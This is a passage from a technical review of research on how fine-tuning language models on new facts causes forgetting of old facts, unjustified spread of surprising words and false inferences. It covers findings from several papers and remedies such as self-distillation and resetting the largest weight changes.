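To look up a place, the model multiplies W by the place's key and compares the result with each answer vector. This gives the logit, or score, of country y for place x:

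s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

The keys aren't all perpendicular, so every lookup also retrieves a little of each fact whose key points in a similar direction. If they were all perpendicular, Milan's key would retrieve only Milan's fact.

Now suppose that the model takes one training step on a new fact, with key k_new and answer a. The usual training error pushes up the score of the correct answer and pushes down the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a learning rate of η, the resulting change in the matrix is

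ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_newᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. To find the effect on Milan, we look Milan up in this change. The score of country y for Milan moves by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_Milan⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which equals cosine similarity when the vectors have length 1. The first factor, the answer side, determines which countries gain and by how much, and the second, the key overlap, determines how much of that change reaches Milan. This is a special case of Ren's formula for a training step, with the key overlap in place of K, which measures how much two prompts depend on the same weights.

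Suppose, for example, that Italy's score for Milan is 1.0 higher than Greece's, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece relative to Italy by 1.5 for Bergadena. Greece's gain for Milan is then 1.5 times the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan, so the model places Milan in Greece once the overlap exceeds two thirds. If the overlap is 0.8, Greece gains 1.2 and overtakes Italy. If the overlap is 0.1, as it might be for a random identifier, Greece gains only 0.15 and Italy stays ahead by 0.85.

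In the experiments, thousands of new facts push Milan towards many different countries, and much of this cancels out. What remains behaves like random noise, and its typical size grows with the square root of the total squared overlap:

S = number of new facts × mean squared overlap with Milan

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is Italy's original lead, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap and the learning rate, and decrease with the strength of the original answer. This fits the larger loss on MaybeKnown facts.

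The derivation rests on several idealisations:

- It adds up single small steps, as if each new fact left its mark independently of the others.
- It holds the keys fixed during fine-tuning, although the drift measurements show that they move.
- It assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these is the correct answer for the held-out place. In the experiments, a limited number of countries recur across all the facts, and the held-out answers come from the same countries.
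- It treats the answer vectors as random directions and the accumulated noise as following a bell curve.
- It uses one matrix, whereas a real model spreads facts over many layers. The researchers extend the derivation to several stores, but leave open how much each one contributes.

They therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Even the predicted order is wrong in one comparison if we take the measured similarities at face value. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like towns could not exceed 10,000 even if every overlap were 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but the drop is at most 4 points for them and 10.3 for the towns. Either raw similarity overstates the overlap that matters, or the model learns to separate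 the identifiers during training, which the formula leaves out because it assumes fixed keys.

### Facts that come back

A related model may help explain why raw similarity could overstate the damage. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) splits each key into a part shared by all facts and a part specific to one fact. When the new answers have something in common, the shared part moves all the old representations in the same direction. This can hide the old facts, but it leaves the differences between them mostly intact.

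They tested this on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on two groups of invented people, A and B, with A's answers drawn from one half of the available towns, employers and so on, and B's from the other. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although A's facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the researchers subtracted the average change in A's scores, only the slow decline remained. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined steadily without collapsing.

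The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each of the network's representations to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part that identifies a particular fact shrinks as the shared shift grows. This does no harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them, and further training reverses it. Zucchet and colleagues may also have seen this kind of early collapse when their models lost old biographies before learning new ones.

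Palit and colleagues found the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, when they taught it random facts about invented people. When the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, the model did not recover the old facts. The kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost answers, so many of the old facts were still in the weights. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

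The choice of answers mattered a great deal here, but Kaplan and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. This may be because they compared answer types after the model had learned all of the invented facts, when a shift caused by arbitrary answers should have largely reversed. How held-out places moved relative to one another also suggests damage to individual facts. But their first experiment used real facts and, as they acknowledge, some of its 15-point loss may be answers the model still stores but no longer gives.

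Overlap between names doesn't easily explain another result. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 facts until it knew all of them, then trained it on a second set of facts. The first set consisted of obscure real-world facts, trivia, or pairs of random eight-character strings. On average, the model retained 47.0% of the obscure facts, 39.8% of the trivia and 13.5% of the random strings. When the second set came from LAMA, a dataset of facts about real entities, the model retained 2.1% of the strings. If overlap between names were all that mattered, facts about real names should have left the random strings nearly untouched.

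At least two explanations could reconcile this with interference. The freshly memorised strings may have been only slightly more probable than competing answers, so that a small change was enough to displace them. Or training on the real-world answers in the second set may have caused a shared shift that hid answers made of random characters. Another result from Chen and colleagues supports the idea that such facts are often hidden. When the second stage consisted of code, mathematics or chat, mixing in a tenth of the original facts raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%, a larger gain than relearning that tenth alone could produce.

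### Training methods that protect old facts

If new facts do harm because they are stored in the same place as old ones, a developer who only needs to teach the question format can try to keep the model from storing new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the attention layers. The model answered 94.6% of the known training questions, learned 1% of the Unknown facts, and kept 93.1% of the held-out facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned the new facts and forgot as much as it did in ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore doesn't require any change to the attention weights, which counts somewhat against the attention-based explanation of Dang and colleagues, although attention patterns can still change when the attention layers receive different inputs from other layers.

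Freezing weights seems to reduce forgetting because the model learns fewer new facts, whichever weights are frozen. When the researchers trained only parts of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 9% of the Unknown facts and kept 92% of the held-out ones in one case, and learned 24% and kept 88% in the other. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights did not curb forgetting, so the researchers had to limit training to one weight matrix in each attention layer.

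For cases where the model should learn the new facts, they used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it picked up the question format, and saved a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then continued training on all the facts with an added penalty:

total error = error on the training answers + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The weight λ was 1. The model can stay close to the teacher and still learn a fact that the teacher hasn't learned. In the simplest version of this formula, the best compromise is an even mixture of the training answer and the teacher's probabilities. The new answer then has at least half of the probability, so it ranks first, and the teacher's other candidates keep their relative order.

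Self-distillation left held-out accuracy about 2 points below its peak. The researchers compared it with several methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs, each at its best setting:

| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
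| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights that seem important) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With a stronger version of elastic weight consolidation, the model kept 86.9% of the held-out facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones. This method normally uses the original training data to estimate which weights matter. The researchers had to use a sample of known facts instead, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

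The associative memory may explain why the other penalties do so little. The size of a weight change depends on the new fact's key and answer, not on whether that key resembles Milan's, so a limit on size can't selectively restrict the changes that could make the model misplace Milan. The damage appears in the scores of competing countries, which self-distillation restrains directly. It does so only on training questions, but the effect carries over to held-out places with similar keys.

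A test with 10,000 name-like towns supports this. The researchers applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. The loss on held-out facts fell from about 10 points to 3 when these were the teacher's most probable tokens, but stayed at about 10 when they were random tokens. Self-distillation also kept the drift of held-out places near 5%, the level seen with random identifiers.

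A penalty on outputs doesn't always work, however. Chen and colleagues added a similar penalty to their second stage of training, and recall of the random strings was 17.5% with it and 17.8% without it. Their second stage contained only unfamiliar facts. In the self-distillation experiment, the teacher already knew half of the facts, so there were correct answers for the penalty to preserve.

To test the remedies on more ordinary data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They measured accuracy on 229 held-out facts and had another model judge response quality.

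| Training on Alpaca | Fall from peak accuracy on held-out facts | Responses preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

Before training, the judge preferred 38.8% of the model's responses. The differences in the last column are small, given that the same untrained model varied by 2 points between evaluations. The peak in the middle column, 86.9%, is the highest accuracy in any of the three runs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached it after three epochs, then fell to 80.3% in the fourth and ended at 79.5%, only 2.6 points (about six questions) below where it started. On this dataset, stopping ordinary fine-tuning after the third epoch would have kept slightly more of the held-out facts than either remedy did at the end of training.

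## One strange sentence about a colour

A single text can change a model's answers across a whole topic, whereas Kaplan and colleagues taught their model at least a thousand invented towns before checking its answers about real cities. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one passage that ends by linking the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The passage gives no reason to change any of these answers, so this is unjustified spread.

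The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call the effect priming, a term from psychology for the way exposure to one thing influences a person's response to something related. They measure hallucination by how much the probability of one particular word rises in places where it doesn't belong. A model can do badly on this measure while still giving the correct answer. In one response, polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In other cases, the new word replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence.

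### 1,320 texts and twelve words

Datasets for model editing mostly contain single triples written out as short statements. Sun and colleagues wanted texts closer to ordinary writing, so they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate most of a new dataset, called Outlandish. It has 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords from four themes:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
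- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that run from plain truth to gibberish. Five of the categories give an idea of the range:

| Category | What one of the texts says | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct real facts | Most states require a degree for this job | teacher |
| Boring story | An artist whose sculpture is on show comes from this country | Tajikistan |
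| Story with lots of characters | A singing kumquat apologises and hands out bowls of this dish | ramen |
| Story involving falsehood | A compass measures a geyser's temperature and points to the nearest serving of this dish | haggis |
| Random story | The words of a fantastical story in shuffled order | vermilion |

The researchers gave each text its own training run, so testing the whole dataset under one set of conditions took 1,320 runs. In some runs, the model trained on Alpaca, the set of instructions and responses that Kaplan and colleagues also used, and the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 consecutive batches. In others, the background data came from Wikipedia and the text appeared in 40 batches. The models were two sizes of PaLM 2, FLAN (an instruction-trained relative of PaLM 2), Gemma 2B and Llama 7B.

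An eighth of the training data is a large share for one text, but the design allows a fair comparison between texts. All 110 "vermilion" texts are tested with the same prompts, and the word's initial probability after a given prompt is the same for every text, so any difference in priming must come from the texts and the training.

### An average of ratios

To measure priming, the researchers used incomplete sentences on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". For each one, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and then averaged the ratios:

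priming score = average over test prompts of (P_after / P_before)

The memorization score is the same ratio computed for a single prompt, the part of the training text before the keyword. It measures how well the model has learned the text.

Suppose there are only two test prompts. After "The colour of sand is", the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 1%, a ratio of 1,000. After "The colour of the sunset is", it rises from 2% to 4%, a ratio of 2. The priming score is (1,000 + 2) / 2 = 501.

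Nearly all of that score comes from the sand prompt, because "vermilion" was so unlikely there before training. If training had no effect on the sunset prompt, the score would only drop to 500.5. Yet the word gained more probability at the sunset prompt, and the model would still pick another word for sand 99 times out of 100. A high priming score therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model often gives the wrong answer. As another check, the researchers let the model write ten more tokens after each prompt and counted how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often after training, in line with the scores.

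The weakness matters more when comparing "vermilion" with "purple", or one model with another, than when comparing texts with the same keyword, since those texts share the starting probabilities.

### Predicting the spread before training

Before training, Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text, including its length, its reading difficulty, the model's overall prediction error on it, and how uncertain the model's prediction was just before the keyword. They then checked which measurement best predicted the logarithm of the priming score.

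The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. The lower this probability, the more priming the text caused. In the plots, texts tended to cause priming when the probability was below roughly one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for all the keywords, for both sizes of PaLM 2, for FLAN, Gemma and Llama, and with either kind of background data.

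A developer could in principle use this to find risky texts before training on them. This is easy with Outlandish because every text has one known keyword, usually at the end. In an ordinary document, the developer would first have to decide which of many unlikely words to worry about.

The link between surprise and priming persisted when the researchers spaced out the repetitions, trying intervals of up to 50 batches. When the text appeared in every twentieth batch, three presentations were enough for the link to appear. Training on two texts from different themes at once caused as much priming as training on each alone.

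*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier paper that used Outlandish, found that models retained facts that conflict with common knowledge for tens of thousands of training steps. The texts that lasted longest fell somewhere between consistent with world knowledge and completely random. The spread to sand and water may not last as long, since a model could retain the text but stop misusing the word.

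### How far the word travels

Priming mostly stays within a theme. After learning a text about vermilion, a model was much more likely to produce the word in sentences about colours than in sentences about countries or jobs, although training had some effect on those too. This rules out the explanation that training made "vermilion" more likely by the same amount everywhere.

It is unclear what the model treats as a colour question. The passage about joy ends with "the color vermilion", and the test prompts about sand and polluted water also contain the word "color". Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly through shared wording, and the same may be true here. Prompts about countries differ from the training text in both wording and meaning, so they can't show which of the two matters. A better test would use sentences that call for a colour without using the word "color", such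 as "Fresh snow is". If the probability of "vermilion" rose as much there, shared wording would be a poor explanation.

This could happen if training on the vermilion text weakened the model's attention to "sand", as training on new facts weakened attention to people's names in Dang and colleagues' models. The rest of the prompt indicates little more than that the answer should be a colour. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues didn't measure attention.

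They also tried putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it. The prompt introduced the text as a strange but true story, said that many strange consequences followed from it, and then gave one of the test sentences. Although this wording encourages the model to apply the story elsewhere, priming was much weaker than after training. The keyword's initial probability also predicted priming much less well, though a link was still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". Prompting seems to cause less unjustified spread than training, and it often leads to more valid inferences.

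### Rewriting the text with stepping stones

The correlation between surprise and priming doesn't show that surprise causes priming. Texts with unlikely keywords also tend to be odd in other ways. They may have stranger plots or worse grammar, and any of these could cause the priming.

To test for causation, the researchers made a text's keyword less surprising without changing the text's claim. They asked Gemini to add explanations and a closely related word before the keyword. One original text reports a claim that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". The rewritten version first says that the banana isn't its usual yellow, then calls it bright red-orange, and finally vermilion. The claim is still false, but "vermilion" is now much easier for the model to predict.

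They did this for the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

Some of this drop could come from selection, because the researchers picked the texts with the highest scores, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. The extra wording might also reduce priming even if it doesn't make the text less surprising. Two other kinds of rewriting help to check both possibilities. In one, Gemini rephrased the text and the researchers shuffled its sentences. In the other, Gemini wrote out what would follow if the text were true. Both reduced priming in PaLM 2, but by less than the stepping stones did.

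This is good evidence that the way a text leads up to a surprising word affects how far the word spreads, but weaker evidence that the model's knowledge is safer overall. This is because the rewritten text distributes the surprise over several words, while the priming score counts only the keyword. A model that began to describe sand as red-orange would still get a good score. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms, which would detect such cases.

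### Why surprise might matter

Ren's formula for a single training step explains only part of the pattern. Under the formula, a more surprising answer causes a larger update. But the gap between prediction and training answer is 0.999 for a word with a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.99999 for a word with a probability of one in a hundred thousand. The first update is therefore almost the same size for both.

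The difference grows over later steps because the less likely word's logit has to rise further. To reach a probability of one half, the first word's logit must rise by about 6.9 relative to its competitors, and the second's by about 11.5. If part of each increase carries over to other prompts about colours, as part of what a model learns about one town carries over to similarly named ones, the less likely word should spread more.

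Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, in which memorising a surprising text requires a larger change to the model and that change causes the priming. If so, the memorisation and priming scores should rise together during training. Over the first five training steps they did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. FLAN has the same architecture as PaLM 2 but also showed a significantly different relationship between the scores, so architecture can't be the whole reason. The researchers write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

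*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) also links surprising training data to forgetting, but focuses on tokens to which the model gives a low probability while being confident of a different one. It finds many of these "confident conflicts" in ordinary fine-tuning data and argues that they cause especially large updates, which overwrite general abilities. When the researchers excluded tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty from the training loss, forgetting on their benchmarks nearly disappeared.

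This suggests that an unlikely word does more harm when it contradicts a confident prediction than when the model is uncertain about what comes next. The Outlandish data could be used to test this, since Sun and colleagues measured both the keyword's probability and the model's uncertainty just before it. They report how well each measurement predicts priming on its own, but identifying a confident conflict requires both. Leaving out the conflicting tokens is of limited use for teaching the model a surprising fact, because those tokens may be the ones that state it.

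### Dropping the largest weight changes

Sun and colleagues found the second remedy by accident. Earlier work on combining models had shown that the largest weight changes, a small share of the total, account for most of what a model learns in fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues confirmed this for their texts. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, PaLM 2 still remembered the text and still primed, but when they kept the next-largest 15% instead, priming fell.

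They therefore tried the opposite of the usual practice. After the 20 training steps, they compared each weight with its value before training, reset the 8% that had changed most in each group, and kept the other changes. They call this "ignore-topk".

| Model | Median cut in priming from stepping stones | Cut in priming from dropping the largest 8% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% (median) |
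| Gemma 2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama 7B | about 50% | about 50% |

A 96% cut would lower the score of 501 in the example above to about 20. PaLM 2 still largely remembered the text, and its next-word predictions on Wikipedia didn't get worse. Dropping only 4% of the changes reduced priming only slightly. For Llama, the method did about as well as rewriting the text. The reduction was much larger for PaLM 2.

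Sun and colleagues call the reason for this puzzling too. They say it may be connected to differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Some of these methods cap the size of updates, which also seems to reduce unintended learning.

The shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe may point to a better explanation. It arises when new answers have something in common, and training on the same keyword 20 times is an extreme case. Part of the update might then make "vermilion" more likely after any prompt about colours, while the rest stores the particular text.

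However, their method removes the strongest direction of a weight update, which changes almost every weight slightly, whereas ignore-topk resets a few weights completely. Their method also lowered recall of the new facts, while ignore-topk mostly preserved what the model learned from the new text. A shared shift would be a much more convincing explanation if both methods reduced priming in the same training run and the changes they removed overlapped heavily.

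### New facts in answers about old ones

Later experiments with a different design found a similar intrusion. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, some models saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats, while others saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with common knowledge.

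After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples. The researchers then looked at facts taught by repetition for which a model now got every question wrong. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact taught later, just as "vermilion" had turned up in answers to unrelated questions.

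Teaching the model each older fact had made a sentence stating it more probable, and in these failed cases a median of 69% of that increase remained. The newer facts seem to have replaced the older ones in the model's answers without fully erasing them, though O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the model could still be made to produce the older ones.

They also taught a model one fact, then ten others, and varied the teaching method separately for the first fact and the later ones to test which choice mattered more.

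| Method for the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures are the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly. The method used for the first fact made no clear difference to this share, but the method used for the later facts changed it a lot. This fits the stepping-stone result, in which rewriting the new text protected the model's other answers.

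Some of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller weight changes, though, rather than from the variety itself. Twenty-four training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Ignore-topk also works by avoiding large weight changes. Varied examples didn't prevent all damage. After the model learned twenty facts from them, its average score on a set of 100 unrelated tasks, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, had fallen from 81% to 62%.

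## From city to country, and the linear links that carry an update

The new facts gave no reason for most of the changes described so far. But when a model learns that Alice has moved from Milan to Paris, it should also change its answer about her country. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) looked for signs, visible before fine-tuning, of whether a model will make such a change. They found a linear relationship between a model's scores for cities and its scores for countries. This relationship helps to predict correct updates and to explain why a model that learns that somebody lives in Indianapolis may then place them in India.

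### Fitting a matrix from cities to countries

The researchers took two prompts, "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", and put thousands of different words in place of X. A few of these words were names, such as "Obama", but most were words like "Lit", for which neither question has an answer. For each word, they recorded the model's logits for 242 cities after the first prompt and for 128 countries after the second. This gave them 10,000 pairs of lists. On half of the pairs, they fitted the matrix W and the constants b that best turn the first list into the second:

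country logits ≈ W × city logits + b

W contains one weight for each city-country pair. The weight for Paris and France is the predicted change in France's logit when Paris's logit rises by 1 and the other cities' logits stay the same. The constants in b give each country a starting score, which is higher for countries that the model outputs often.

They tested the fit on the other half of the pairs. For each country, they compared the predicted logits with the real ones using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The average correlation across countries was 0.89. Since a constant can't raise a correlation measured within one country, this figure reflects W alone.

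A high correlation doesn't mean that W contains correct geography, so Peng and colleagues also checked whether W is precise, meaning that its largest weights join true pairs. For 42% of the cities, the largest weight was on the right country. For 67% of the countries, the largest weight came from a city in that country. Below the top weights, W matches real geography much less well. Chicago has the most influence on Iraq's score, and Baghdad comes fifth.

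In arithmetic, the correlation is high but the precision is low. The logits after "X+1=" predict those after "X+2=" with a correlation of 0.93, higher than for cities and countries. But this correlation comes mostly from W matching each number with itself. If "3" is a likely answer to the first question, it is also a likely answer to the second, whatever X is, although the correct rule for addition would match "3" with "4".

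The way a name splits into tokens makes a similar difference. Models often split names into several tokens, and the researchers scored only the first one. They compared countries whose first token is the complete name (such as "USA"), places where it is one word of a longer name ("North" for North America), and places where it is a fragment of a word ("Br" for Brunei). The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.87 for all three groups. But a correct match was among the five largest weights in 49% of cases for complete names, 10% for words from a longer name and 0% for fragments.

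### Does the link carry a new fact?

W describes a model with fixed weights. It matters for fine-tuning only if the model's logits also change together when its weights are updated. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for one step on facts such as where somebody lives, then used W to predict the change in the logits for related answers from the change in the logits for the trained answers. For city to country, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.79, a little below the 0.89 for the logits themselves.

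The link also persists after much longer training. A W fitted on Llama 3 8B still predicted the country logits in the version that Meta later trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. The links were more resilient in larger models than in smaller ones.

They then fine-tuned the 3B model on one kind of fact and counted how often it gave the matching answer for another kind. The table compares these transfer rates with the rates expected from random guessing.

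| Trained on → tested on | Correlation of logits | Correlation of changes | Largest weight is right | Transfer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 0.79 | 42% | 53.70% | 0.78% |
| City in English → city in Spanish | 0.70 | 0.79 | 91% | 39.10% | 0.41% |
| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.00% | 9.09% |
| X+1 → X×2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 10% | 8.18% | 9.09% |
| Food with the same taste → taste | 0.47 | 0.47 | 28% | 19.44% | 10.00% |
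| Fruit with the same colour → colour | 0.48 | 0.46 | 25% | 11.60% | 6.67% |
| CEO → company | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9% | 4.34% | 1.00% |
| City in English → city in Chinese | 0.58 | 0.46 | 10% | 2.49% | 0.41% |

Transfer was common only where the correlation was strong and W was fairly precise. The arithmetic result is worse than guessing because the model learns, for example, that X+1 is 3 and then answers that X+2 is also 3. A strong correlation with a wrong W therefore produces errors more reliably than no correlation.

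Among the successful pairs, however, the more precise ones don't always transfer more often. English city names match their Spanish versions far more precisely than cities match countries, yet they transfer less often. Both properties seem necessary, but with so few pairs, the table is weaker evidence for an exact formula.

### How Indianapolis ends up in India

For Indianapolis, the weight on the USA is −0.05 and the weight on India is 0.15. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the logit of Indianapolis for some person by 10, a made-up figure, and leaves the other cities' logits alone. W then predicts that the country logits change as follows:

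USA: −0.05 × 10 = −0.5

India: 0.15 × 10 = +1.5

India gains 2 points on the USA, which multiplies its odds relative to the USA by e², or about 7.4. If the USA was ahead by less than 2 points, the model now answers "India".

Peng and colleagues attribute such links to a superficial similarity between the words. In the cases they examined where the model named the right country because W gave it a high weight, that weight was between 0.47 and 0.58. For Indianapolis, no country's weight exceeds 0.17. They suggest that a low maximum weight may mean W is unreliable for that city, which a developer could check before fine-tuning.

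The starting scores in b can also decide the outcome. Helsinki has a weight of 0.42 on Finland and only 0.11 on Sweden, but the model placed its new Helsinki resident in Sweden because Sweden had a much higher starting score. For Karnataka, an Indian state that was on the list of cities, the largest weight was on Rwanda, but the model still answered "India" because India is a common answer. This counts as a successful transfer.

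The Karnataka case shows a weakness in the comparison with random guessing. The list includes many American cities, so a model that always answered "USA" would score well above 0.78% without transferring anything. That can't explain the whole result, since the model also gave correct answers for cities in China and Denmark. A stricter comparison would count how often the model named the right country before it learned the city. It would also check whether the same training changed the model's answers about the person's birthplace or other people's countries. Without those checks, the 54% shows that the model gave many correct answers after learning the new facts, but not whether training also changed answers it shouldn't have.

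The hallucinations here are false inferences from a new fact, like those that Huang and colleagues measure, and not losses of old facts.

### Are the links in the vocabulary?

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the vector that represents that token with a vector computed from the prompt. Training on "Alice lives in the city of Paris" moves the vector for the prompt "Alice lives in the city of" towards the one for Paris. If the vector for France points in a similar direction, and the prompt about Alice's country depends on the same weights, the training should also raise France's score for that prompt.

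The associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues describe also allows for this, although the type of answer hardly mattered in their experiments with invented towns. In Peng's experiments, both questions are about the same person, so most of the variation should come from the answers.

To test whether the vocabulary matters, Peng and colleagues kept Llama's word vectors but replaced its layers with a much simpler network. It averages the vectors of the words in the prompt, which discards their order, and passes the result through one new feed-forward layer. They trained this network on 1,024 paired statements, such as one placing X in Shanghai and another placing X in China. Then they taught it only the cities of new people and asked it for their countries.

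The network named the right country 97.66% of the time when the training pairs were true: Shanghai and China, Tokyo and Japan, and Paris and France. When the researchers changed the pairs, so that people in Shanghai lived in Japan, those in Tokyo in France and those in Paris in China, its answers matched the new pairs only 22.66% of the time. When they replaced each name with its first letter, the figure was 36.72%. Guessing among three countries would give about 33%. The training pairs were equally consistent in all three cases, so the transfer depended on how the vectors for the cities and countries were already related, not on consistency alone.

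This is stronger causal evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed only the pairing. It shows that Llama's vocabulary can support this kind of transfer in a very simple network. The full model may also transfer updates in other ways. CEO to company, for example, reached 58.59% in the simple network but 4.34% in the full model, although the two tests are hard to compare if the simple network had only three companies to choose from. Peng and colleagues leave open why the links form and which training texts produce them. Huang and colleagues offer a theory, based on low-rank weights, of a related kind of association.

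### Teaching a model that Paris has a crab

Alice's country is another fact about Alice, but a new fact can also support conclusions about other subjects. If every European city mentioned so far in a novel has a crab as its emblem, then Munich probably does too, even though the novel hasn't mentioned it yet. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which existing facts a model can use to draw such conclusions.

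They call a fact active if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) report an extreme case of models storing facts they can't use. Their models memorised invented biographies almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer almost no questions about the other half.

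Mehri and Schütze built their test as follows:

1. They took a relation that the model already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each possible answer a randomly chosen animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra".
2. They fine-tuned the model on the animals of some of the places, without mentioning continents. The training sentences described a novel in which each place has an animal emblem, in four different wordings.
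3. They asked for the animals of held-out places, in a fifth wording. The model had to choose among the animals used for that relation.
4. They calculated accuracy separately for each continent and averaged the results, so a model that always answered "crab" would do no better than chance.

Because the labels are random, the model can't have read in pre-training that Munich's emblem in this novel is a crab, and nothing about Europe suggests crabs over zebras. The researchers also removed labels close in meaning to a relation's subjects or answers. To answer correctly for Munich, the model has to use something it already represents about Munich and the European places in the training set.

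The fictional frame also prevents conflicts with old facts, because an emblem in an unfamiliar novel doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. A plain statement that links Paris with a crab might contradict what the model has learned about Paris, and the experiment would then partly measure how easily training overwrites old facts. The new facts are arbitrary enough that the model has little basis for predicting them before training.

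Whether "crab" for Munich is justified spread depends on how many European cities the model has been trained to link with "crab". After one, there would be hardly any support for it. After many, with every Asian city labelled "zebra", the inference is reasonable but still not certain. Mehri and Schütze object to the assumption that a model should state only what its training text contains or entails, because models are useful partly for their uncertain inferences. A wrong emblem for Munich is therefore a failed inference rather than the loss of a known fact. The test also forces the model to pick an animal, so it can't show whether the model would name one if it didn't have to.

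### Readability and recall

The researchers suspected that a model can build on a fact if a simple classifier could read it from the model's representation of the subject. Before fine-tuning, they took the vector at the last token of each subject's name and compressed it to 16 numbers. They then trained a linear probe to predict the original answer, such as the continent, from these numbers and tested it on subjects it had not seen. They measured how readable the relation is by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the most common answer from the probe's accuracy. All the subjects used to train and test the probe came from the fine-tuning set, not from the places kept for the final test.

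They applied this to 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six relations were about towns, such as a town's region or population band. The other 64 came from existing collections and had subjects such as people and companies. Every model learned all of its training labels, so incomplete training does not explain the failures on held-out subjects.

For each measure, the table gives the range, across the 11 models, of its correlation with accuracy on held-out subjects. "Allowing for" means the researchers first removed the part of the relationship that the other measures could explain.

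| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Readability, allowing for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Readability, allowing for all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, allowing for readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

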